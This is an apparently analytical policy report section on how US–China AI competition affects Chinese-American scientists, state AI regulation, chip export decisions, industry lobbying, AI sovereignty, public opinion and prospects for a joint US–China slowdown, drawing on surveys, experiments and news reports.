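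### What the scientists reported

Xie, Lin and colleagues, in *Caught in the crossfire*, a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in America between December 2021 and March 2022. SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary from a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, gives the main results:

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers.
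- 61% had considered leaving the United States.
- Of those with federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.
- 89% still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

The scientists' reasons for feeling unsafe matter most for the charge against the arms-race framing. Asked why they felt unsafe, 67% cited government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65% cited anti-Asian hate and violence, while only 38% cited American officials' frequent attacks on the Chinese government or its policies. Among those avoiding grants, 84% feared legal trouble over mistakes on forms.

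Xie and colleagues have no comparable survey from before 2018, and people with a grievance may be more willing to answer an online questionnaire. Xie and Lin also chair the data and research committee of an advocacy group, according to Asian American Scholar Forum's *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2023). The survey's percentages may be too high for Chinese scientists as a whole, though these limits don't make the answers untrue.

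They also used a database of more than 200 million papers, rather than people's own accounts, to find scientists with Chinese surnames who first published in America and later gave an address abroad. Departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and SCCEI puts the increase after the China Initiative began at 75%. If that compares 2018 with 2021, departures had grown by about two-thirds in the eight years before the programme and then grew by three-quarters in three years. The acceleration is consistent with investigations driving people away. But China was also offering more money and prestige, and the later period includes the pandemic, so the programme probably caused only part of the rise.

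The damage also reached scientists who were not Chinese. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, ran its own investigations into foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences afterwards, and that their work had less impact. Of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study, about half were of Chinese heritage, and two had lost their government funding for several years.

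### Whether threat stories cause prejudice

Experiments can show more easily than surveys whether talk of a Chinese threat changes how Americans treat their neighbours, because researchers randomly assign what each participant reads.

The researchers writing in The Diplomat recruited about 2,000 Americans for three experiments. Participants read short news items, the last of which was about China. Some read about Chinese espionage in America, for example, and others about the Chinese government's regulation of religion. Participants then rated 18 invented job applicants, all born in the United States, on qualities such as friendliness and trustworthiness.

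People who had read about espionage gave Chinese American applicants lower ratings for jobs as a marketing analyst and as an IT specialist at a government contractor, but not for a job as a history teacher. News about China's domestic policies did not change ratings. Those who had read about espionage also gave Russian Americans lower ratings, so the effect was not purely about race. The researchers describe the effect as limited in size and scope.

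The abstract of Francis-Tan's *How does the perception of China impact Americans' attitudes towards Asian Americans?* appears to describe the same experiments. Francis-Tan concludes that the results fit "statistical discrimination" better than racial prejudice. Statistical discrimination means judging a person by what one believes about the average member of a group, without necessarily disliking the group. An employer who does this may feel fair, but the applicant still loses the job, so the claim about harm doesn't depend on the claim about motive.

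Other experiments have had mixed results. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* found that stories of a Chinese threat increased both support for hawkish policy and resentment of Asian Americans, particularly among Republicans. The effects did not depend on whether the threat was to the United States or to another country. Robert Ralston described their country's decline to Americans without blaming anyone, and still found a small rise in anti-Asian sentiment. By contrast, *The Politicization of COVID-19 and Anti-Asian Racism in the United States* (Kim 2024) tested messages linking the virus to China and found no effect on any measure of racial attitudes.

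Kim's result seems to conflict with research cited by Lee, in which three weeks of "China virus" talk in the media offset 13 years of declining bias against Asian Americans. Both may be right, because by the time Kim ran his experiment, Americans had probably heard the virus linked to China so often that one more message changed little. If so, such experiments understate the effect of talk that goes on for years, and the same may be true of experiments on talk of an AI race with China.

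A larger study, *The moral filter of patriotic prejudice* (He and Xie, 2022), shows how closely distrust of Chinese people is linked to fear of China. In May 2021, about 4,000 Americans saw pictures of the same East Asian man, placed at random in Beijing, Tokyo or New York, and rated him from 1 to 7.

| Where the man lived | Trustworthiness | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 5.12 | 5.43 |
| Tokyo | 5.10 | 5.40 |
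| Beijing | 4.79 | 5.26 |

When the man lived in Beijing, trust was 0.19 points lower among the participants least worried about China and 0.54 points lower among the most worried. Lee overstates this result by calling the relationship causal. He and Xie randomly assigned where the man lived, but not participants' fear of China, which they measured near the end of the survey. Fear of China may make people distrust the Chinese, or people who already distrust the Chinese may be quicker to see China as a threat.

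The man in Tokyo did as well as the man in New York. He might have done worse in the 1980s, when Americans feared Japan as an economic rival. Japan was then a democracy and an American ally, so hostility towards it could not have been a reaction to dictatorship. Americans seem to become hostile to whichever Asian country they see as a rival, and then to people who only look as if they come from there.

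These experiments tested news about spying, disease, national decline and China in general, and none mentioned AI. The spying news is the closest match to the AI debate, where accusations of theft and distillation are prominent. It is reasonable to expect that these accusations also make people trust some Chinese Americans a little less, but nobody has measured this.

### Replies to the charge

People accused of xenophobia usually answer that they object to China's one-party government, not to its people. Anthropic says in its May 2026 policy paper that it focuses on the Communist Party because that is the regime most able to use advanced AI to entrench authoritarian rule. It adds that "we do not seek to undermine the interests or ingenuity of the Chinese people". The paper credits Chinese laboratories with world-class talent and lists Chinese citizens, including ethnic minorities, among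 the victims of the party's surveillance.

Most of the critics accept this distinction. *How China threat narratives feed anti-Asian racism and how to fight back*, a guide for campaigners, separates exaggerated claims of a Chinese threat from legitimate criticism of the Chinese government. In the experiments reported in The Diplomat, news about Beijing's conduct at home did not affect ratings of Chinese Americans, so it seems possible to condemn repression in Xinjiang without making life harder for them.

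The distinction is harder to maintain with espionage, because part of the audience may ignore it even when a speaker draws it carefully. A report about Chinese spies is also about a government, but readers still marked down applicants born in America. Lee reports that a third of Americans in 2022 thought Asian Americans were more loyal to their country of origin than to the United States, up from a fifth a year earlier.

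Another reply is that Chinese dissidents share the concern. The human rights lawyer Teng Biao, who lives in exile in America, has warned for years about China's "high-tech totalitarianism", and Uyghur exiles have campaigned against the companies that sell surveillance equipment to the authorities in Xinjiang. Calling their fears anti-Chinese would be absurd. Even Liu, a critic of Anthropic, cut short a passage about communism because he worried that the censors would block it. But someone can oppose surveillance in China without wanting America to race, and suspicion of Chinese people can harm a dissident in America as much as anyone.

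A more suspicious reply is that Beijing uses the charge to deflect criticism. Chinese state media do take up the theme. In July 2023 the state news agency, Xinhua (2023), accurately reported the finding by Xie and colleagues that about a third of scientists of Chinese descent (35%) felt unwelcome in America. Beijing also discourages its own leading AI researchers from visiting the United States. This is hypocritical, but it does not change how the United States treated Gang Chen. American officials could deprive Beijing of the argument by treating these scientists better.

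The last reply is that even complete proof of prejudice would not change whether most statements about chips and benchmarks are true. If someone's dislike of the Chinese leads him to say that the best Chinese model is eight months behind, he is still correct if the tests are right.

### How prejudice could distort the estimates

That reply works best for things that people can measure. Where the evidence is thin, prejudice can influence judgement more, and it could lead people to either underestimate or overestimate China. McInerney notes that techno-orientalism has always included two opposite pictures, the East as backward and the East as frighteningly advanced. Someone who believes the first will assume that Chinese companies can only copy, and may be surprised by an advance such as DeepSeek's method for saving memory, while someone who believes the second may take every Chinese release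 to mean that America has lost.

Americans in He and Xie's study rated the man 0.33 points less trustworthy if he lived in Beijing rather than New York, but only 0.16 points less competent. This suggests that if Americans judge the Chinese government as they judge this man, they will make a larger error about whether China will keep its word than about what it can build.

The premise that China is close behind is mostly a judgment about competence, and tests can correct it if it is wrong. The premise that no agreement could bind Beijing is mostly a judgment about trustworthiness, and an official who underestimates Chinese good faith may never find out, because he will not make the offer that would test it. Still, judging a government with a long record is very different from judging a stranger from a photograph, and some distrust of that record is reasonable.

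Americans who argue for caution about AI also come under suspicion. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* reports that in May 2026 allies of the technology industry criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on the dangers of AI with two Chinese scholars. Some commentators also suggested that Chinese propaganda was partly behind local opposition to data centres, but experts told Semafor it was far-fetched to think China was meaningfully driving it. If inviting a Chinese expert to speak becomes a political risk, fewer politicians will do it, and American policymakers will know less about how people in China see the dangers.

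### Chinese-born researchers in America

Critics also warn that suspicion drives away the people American AI depends on. The best broad count, by the Chicago think tank MacroPolo, is now four years old. It used papers accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022 to identify roughly the top fifth of researchers. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The country of someone's first degree is only a rough guide to where they were born, but American AI clearly relies heavily on people from China.

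So far most of them have stayed. Qian cites a count in which 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still there in 2025, a period that includes most of the China Initiative and the visa restrictions that followed. Far fewer left than one might expect from a survey in which 61% had considered leaving, but the two groups differ, and considering a move is easier than making one. SCCEI notes that the largest exodus was in the life sciences, where more than 1,000 scientists left in 2021.

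The number of Chinese scientists who settle in America may matter more than the number who leave. In 2020 about 5,800 students from China earned American doctorates in science and engineering, 17% of the total. Between 2005 and 2015, about 87% of such graduates said they intended to stay. At that rate, America would gain some 5,000 Chinese scientists from one year's graduates, nearly twice the 2,621 who left in 2021. The comparison is rough because the two numbers cover different groups, but it suggests that America was still gaining talent from China. It would stop gaining if too few students came, and 86% of the scientists in the survey thought recruiting top international students had become harder than five years earlier.

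Public statements by AI companies can also drive researchers away. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese-born physicist, wrote in 2025 that Anthropic's statements about China accounted for about 40% of his decision to leave the company. He went to Google DeepMind, so America did not lose him. This is a single case, but it directly links an AI company's statements to a researcher's decision to leave.

### Whether any of this bears on a slowdown

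Of the three claims, the claim of harm has the strongest evidence, but that evidence comes mostly from investigations and from news about spying. Arms-race talk about AI probably adds to the harm, though nobody has shown how much. Some well-known statements about Chinese AI do use old racial images. The published evidence does not show that prejudice motivates the AI executives who warn about China.

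This harm could affect the American lead most directly by driving researchers away. If one in ten researchers with Chinese first degrees left, American institutions would lose about 4% of their top AI researchers. That alone would hardly change a seven-month lead, since China is shorter of chips than of talented researchers. But a few of those who left might take valuable ideas with them, and security rules can't stop people from taking what they remember. Officials who worry about losing the lead therefore have a selfish reason to treat these researchers well.

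Trust matters more for a joint slowdown. Chinese AI researchers would have to advise their government on whether an American offer was genuine. If they believe American laboratories are acting out of hostility to China, they will probably advise against accepting the offer, even if they are wrong about the motive. ChinaTalk describes these researchers as the Chinese group in closest contact with American AI, and says they believed until recently that both sides wanted much the same thing.

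But the charge of xenophobia is not an argument for slowing down. Amodei wants both a slowdown and tighter restrictions on China. A country that plans to use up part of its lead has more reason to protect the rest, so a one-sided slowdown could put Chinese-born employees under closer scrutiny than a race would. Security rules that apply to everyone with access to model weights, wherever they were born, would reduce that harm whether or not the country slows down.

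## How comparisons of national strength and sovereignty shape policy

Comparisons with China usually enter American policy when a ranking or a new Chinese model attracts attention, companies and officials cite it, and someone proposes adding or removing a rule. The comparison does not always cause the decision, which is sometimes made first.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had issued in 2023. He had promised to do so during his campaign, so the reason cannot have been DeepSeek's R1 model, which was released the same day. But R1 gave his officials a better argument for the decision. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that R1 proved Trump right, and said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", Transformer reports.

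### The attempt to override state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the arms race to China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

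On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin overstates the opposition, because supporters such as Cruz voted with the majority once they knew they had lost. The vote was still a defeat for the argument from China in its first big test in Congress.

Trump revived the idea that autumn. On 19 November 2025 he called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and warned that China could "easily catch" America without one, as IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025) reported. On 11 December he signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and denying some federal broadband money to states whose laws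 the administration considered "onerous". Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"* notes that the order made an exception for child protection.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration had to rely on pressure and lawsuits. The results varied by state:

- **Utah.** A Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed that developers of the largest models publish safety plans, report safety incidents within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate.
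- **Colorado.** The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the state's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.
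- **Connecticut.** The governor signed a broad AI law although an industry group had asked him to veto it.

By June 2026 states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Congress also tried again to block state laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a House draft that would block them for three years, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing it. In July a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, said that a new version would let stricter state laws stand.

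After a year and a half, the comparison with China had led to an executive order and some successful pressure on states, but Congress had not overridden their laws.

The laws would hardly have affected the race, since such testing and reporting rules would shorten America's lead by only a few days. The industry also has reasons unrelated to China for wanting a single rulebook. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster use of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Complying with many different state laws does cost money, but it would even if China had no AI industry. A strict national law could solve that problem as well as a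 weak one, but the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome" one in the framework it sent to Congress in March 2026.

### Selling the H200 to China

The two sides in the dispute over chips cited competition with China in support of opposite policies. Amodei wanted tighter controls because China, if it built powerful AI first, "could surpass us economically and militarily". Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". Sacks agreed with Nvidia. He defined winning as the world running on American technology, and he preferred Chinese AI companies to depend on American chips rather than have a reason to make their own.

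After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the company could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25% of the proceeds. Trump wrote that the decision would "keep America's lead in AI". Three days later he signed an executive order against state AI laws that he said would help China catch up.

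Those two decisions are hard to reconcile, because large sales of advanced chips threaten far more of America's lead than state safety rules do.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Tencent was to get 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

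The policy changed again in November 2026, though not because of any new measurement of the lead. After the spying allegations that led to Huang's resignation, critics in both parties attacked the administration's handling of chip sales, and the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad. Eleven days after Huang resigned, Nvidia's board reinstated him under pressure from Trump and Vice President JD Vance, which increased the anger in Congress. Leaders of both parties in the House now support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

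The size of America's lead seems to have had very little effect on whether the sales were allowed. Huang's access to the president helped to get them allowed, and a scandal about him strengthened the campaign to stop them.

### Who promotes the race and what they gain

Transformer traces the industry's use of the race with China as an argument to 2017. That year, according to a New Yorker report it cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch".

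The table gives some later examples from Transformer's account and from a 2023 analysis by the AI Now Institute.

| Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook (2018) | America would fall behind Chinese competitors | fewer limits on facial recognition, and no break-up of Facebook |
| Scale AI | China spends three times as much on AI | more military spending on AI |
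| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm (2024) | a safety bill would let China take the lead | defeat of California's SB 1047 |
| American Edge Project, funded by Meta (2025) | state laws would help China surge ahead | no "patchwork" of state AI laws |
| OpenAI (2025) | America must prevail over Chinese "authoritarian AI" | data centres, government customers, freer use of copyrighted text |

AI Now groups the industry's demands under antitrust, privacy and subsidies. On antitrust, Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg warned in 2019 that Chinese companies "are not going to be broken up". In 2021 the CCIA published a paper describing several competition bills as threats to national security. Twelve former defence and intelligence officials then signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies. Meanwhile, Beijing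 was taking tougher antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent. In July 2021 President Biden rejected the industry's argument in an order saying that America should answer foreign monopolies with more competition at home.

On privacy, lobbyists compared American companies with Chinese ones that supposedly had free access to everyone's data. The lobbyists treated Chinese companies as if they shared the power of the Chinese state. AI Now replies that China's state surveillance is well documented, but that Chinese law increasingly restricts what companies may do with personal data.

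The argument has been most effective at winning public money. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in military spending on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million that year to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. When the commission closed, Schmidt founded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* says that companies once used the race mainly to resist regulation, and that it now also brings them investment and subsidies.

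Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The 99 to 1 vote shows this is an exaggeration. Even when the lobbying seemed to work, it is hard to tell how much difference it made. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but his main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people would use them.

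In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million. It opposes policies that it says "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

Transformer grants that some advocates of the race with China are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Chinese companies do distil American models at large scale, and a Chinese lead in hacking skills would do harm. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries, and he has kept that view even while delaying his own company's next model.

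People who favour restrictions have funders and interests as well. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded research at CSET and RAND that informed the Biden administration's thinking about China, and it has close links with Anthropic. Transformer discloses that the foundation is its main funder. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the free world's survival depended on beating China, then started an investment fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in companies that supply power, chips and data centres.

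How selectively someone uses the argument is a better sign of self-interest than whether they have a stake. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House brought up China in support of every policy it requested. The copyright request has some logic, since Chinese developers may train on books that American companies cannot legally use. But a company that cites the same rival against every rule it dislikes probably opposed the rules first and chose the argument afterward.

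### Mutually assured deregulation

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues in "Mutually Assured Deregulation" that countries are dropping AI safety rules because they fear each other, and that this makes all of them less safe. The title plays on "mutually assured destruction", the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

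He calls the belief behind this the "Regulation Sacrifice". People who hold it think that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Abiri says the belief depends on three assumptions and disputes each one:

1. *Speed produces a lasting lead.* He replies that AI spreads too fast for that, and cites a finding that the gap in performance between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
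2. *Rules slow innovation a good deal.* He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to create electric carmakers such as Tesla and BYD.
3. *The country that skips the rules is safer.* He replies that deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier now, could put biological weapons within reach of small groups in a few years, and could later lead countries to deploy AI systems that nobody controls.

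Abiri's answer to the first assumption relies on a misleading number, because a small difference in test scores can correspond to a lag of several months. But a seven-month lead is still short, so he is probably right that a burst of speed gives only a temporary advantage.

Abiri's answer to the second is weaker. He acknowledges in a footnote that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and lessons from regulating car exhaust may not apply to software that changes every few months. His answer also offers little to people who want a slowdown. If good rules do not slow development, they are worth having, but they will not give researchers more time. *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay on the same question, makes a stronger case. It accepts that guardrails may stifle some innovation and argues that America's lead is large enough for the country to adopt them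 anyway.

The word "mutually" is the least supported part of Abiri's thesis. He has plenty of evidence that American politicians and companies openly cite China as a reason to avoid rules, but for China he relies mostly on one case. In July 2023 Beijing published its rules on *generative AI* (systems that produce text, images and other content). They were milder than the draft, which would have required every company to get a licence before launching a product and to guarantee that its output was true. Abiri connects the change to competition with America. But he also calls the accuracy requirement unrealistic, which would have been a good reason to drop it anyway. He admits that evidence about Beijing's motives is "more circumstantial", since its officials deliberate in private.

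Chinese officials do complain about America. At the United Nations in 2023, China's ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of pursuing "technological hegemony". He was objecting to American restrictions on China and did not use the complaint to argue for fewer rules at home. Beijing has since added rules. The evidence suggests that the United States cites its rival to avoid regulation and that China does not.

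### What China restricts

Trump argued in November 2025 that state laws would let China gain ground because it had fewer barriers, according to IBTimes UK. But China has more binding national rules on AI than the United States.

| Chinese rules on | In force since | Main requirements | What they limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| generative AI | August 2023 | companies serving the public register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values" | content, and which products reach the public |
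| labelling | September 2025 | visible labels and hidden markers on text, images, sound and video made by AI | content that could deceive people |
| humanlike services, such as companion chatbots | July 2026 | in the December 2025 draft: reminders that the user is talking to a machine, help for users in crisis, protection of minors | how chatbots treat their users |

None of these rules limits how much compute a company may use or how capable its models may become. The generative AI rules do not cover research or internal use, so a Chinese company can train the most powerful model it can and use it to build the next one. A national safety framework published in 2025 discusses the danger that AI could escape human control, but companies do not have to follow it.

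So Trump's comparison is wrong about AI regulation in general, because a Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public faces checks that no American company faces. It is more accurate about rules for the most dangerous abilities of frontier models. None of the three Chinese rules requires developers of the largest models to publish plans for preventing disasters, as Utah's bill would have done.

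China's AI rules mainly delay or shape what the public sees, so they do little to slow the country's progress towards more capable models. Critics of American policy are therefore mistaken when they cite the rules, as they sometimes do, as proof that Beijing is already being careful. The rules do show that Beijing can regulate AI companies quickly and make them comply. *China's AI Policies* (2026), a draft survey, also finds that the central government coordinates the industry more actively than Washington does. If Chinese leaders wanted a slowdown, they would probably find it easier to impose one than an American president would.

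In the summer of 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should be "always under human control" and called for more laws, monitoring and emergency plans, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The speech is not binding, but it makes it harder to claim that Chinese leaders reject the idea of controlling AI.

### AI sovereignty

*AI sovereignty* is a state's control over the chips, models, data and rules that its use of AI depends on. China's version grew out of an older doctrine, *cyber sovereignty*, which holds that every state may govern the networks on its territory without outside interference. The Chinese government applied the idea to the internet in a 2010 white paper, and Xi promoted it to other countries in a 2015 speech. The government uses the doctrine to justify blocking foreign websites, and its rules on what chatbots may say follow from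 the same principle.

Control over networks is less useful if another country can cut off the supply of equipment, so China combines the doctrine with a drive for self-reliance. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that China must master "core technologies such as high-end microchips and foundational software".

These aims could make restraint easier, because Beijing has already accepted slower progress for the sake of independence, as when it held Chinese companies back from buying Nvidia's H200 chips. It might accept a similar slowdown for the sake of safety.

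In other ways the same aims make restraint harder. A state that rejects outside interference in its networks will be reluctant to let foreigners inspect its data centres. And a China with its own chips, data and methods would keep going if America slowed down.

America has its own sovereignty doctrine, though few people call it that. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump told other leaders that his country would not allow anyone to "control and stifle" AI. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he opposed any form of "robust" regulation, but Daily Sabah reports the word as "globalist". If he said "robust", he was rejecting strong rules of any kind, whereas "globalist" would reject only rules from outside the country and leave room for American ones.

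Trump issued his own order on AI oversight in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Only control AI needs is high IQ President’*, but he has fought most attempts by others to write rules. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that he said in September he did not want to govern AI with Xi because it would hurt American companies.

#### Other countries

Many other governments want more control over the AI they use. AI Now Institute credits Nvidia with coining the phrase "sovereign AI", and Nvidia benefits when countries build their own data centres. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion plan for "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI chips, and France announced around €110 billion in investment pledges. Most of these projects would run on American chips, so they would make countries less dependent on American models but more dependent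 on American hardware.

Countries that depend on American AI can lose access to it through a decision made in Washington. In June 2026, a US order against foreign users led Anthropic to take two models offline for everyone. A foreign ministry or hospital that had built its work around those models would have lost them because of a government that people in its country could not vote for. The US also controls the supply of chips, and its November rule on rented chips requires data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get American licences.

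As an alternative, Chinese president Xi Jinping has proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, perhaps based in Shanghai, to set rules for AI. Countries that relied on a shared cloud run by China would only be exchanging one foreign supplier for another, whereas nobody can take back model weights that a country has downloaded.

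A downloaded model cannot be taken back, which appeals to a government worried about being cut off. It is also a problem for anyone who wants restraint, because no government could recall a widely downloaded model that turned out to be dangerous. American restrictions can also push countries towards Chinese models, and American officials may then cite the popularity of those models as a reason to race.

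A country can protect its sovereignty without joining the race, however. A government that wants dependable software for tax offices and hospitals does not need the world's most capable model, and a year-old one that it controls may suit it better. Such countries would lose little if frontier development slowed. Because they bear the risks of frontier AI without building it, some would welcome common rules. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at the November summit that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk".

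Policies that favour national champions make such rules harder to agree. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, says these policies are a poor way to build trust, and finds that they appear to help the countries that already have the largest technology companies. Most countries that copy America and China by adopting them are therefore competing on terms that favour those two.

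### What the public prefers

Polls suggest that American voters would forgive politicians for falling behind China, though the questions only approximate that choice. Politicians who invoke China often imply that voters would not.

In June 2024 YouGov asked American voters to choose between "a careful controlled approach" and moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. In a second question, which named China, half the voters wanted America to use its advantage to stop any country from building very powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted America to build such AI as fast as possible to outpace China.

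The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, commissioned that poll, and the wording helped its side. The first question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose. The cautious answer to the second question assumed that America could stop other countries, so voters could choose it without accepting a Chinese lead.

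A spring 2025 survey is harder to dismiss because Gallup ran it with Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, which warns that America could lose to China. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Respondents preferred keeping the rules by 80% to 9%. The question did not mention China, though, and support might fall if it did.

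Both polls are older than the events of 2026. More recent polls show that AI worries voters, but not what they would give up to slow it. In an Annenberg poll, 61% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, opposed a new data centre in their community, according to *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026). People can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity prices and still want America to stay ahead. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Those voters were also responding to an unpopular war with Iran and petrol prices, so the Democrats' victory was not a vote on AI alone.

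Chinese opinion appears to be far more favourable. In an Edelman survey published in November 2025, trust in AI was 87% in China and 32% in the United States. People in China may be careful about what they tell a pollster when their government promotes a technology so heavily. But if the difference is roughly right, American leaders face much more public pressure to slow AI down than Chinese leaders do.

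## Whether a joint slowdown could be agreed and checked

America could slow AI development without falling behind China if China slowed down too. Beijing would have to agree, and each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. By early December 2026, neither government had committed to any slowdown. They had agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other about serious incidents and, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, to keep people involved in major military operations.

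### What the two governments have agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. As the talks began, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). By the end of the visit, the two governments had set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised to open a channel for communicating about incidents.

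The US and China did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security.

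Such a channel could be useful. If a swarm of agents like OpenAI's broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the call would come after the accident, and the channel wouldn't require either country to slow down to make another accident less likely.

Trump also said that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed a lead of at least a year, which is longer than most careful estimates, and said he was "not looking to open it up" to China. That position is a problem for any joint slowdown, because neither country can prove it has slowed down without giving the other some access to its AI work. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

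Bessent, who leads the talks for America, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not propose any limits, but shared tests could matter later, because two countries would struggle to agree to stop at a dangerous level of capability if they measured it differently.

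The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against the risks of AI and said that it must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". This was a real change from September. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that nobody has announced what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The leaders were also due to settle the details of the incident channel in Shenzhen, according to The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*, but Trump and Bessent gave none in their reported remarks afterwards.

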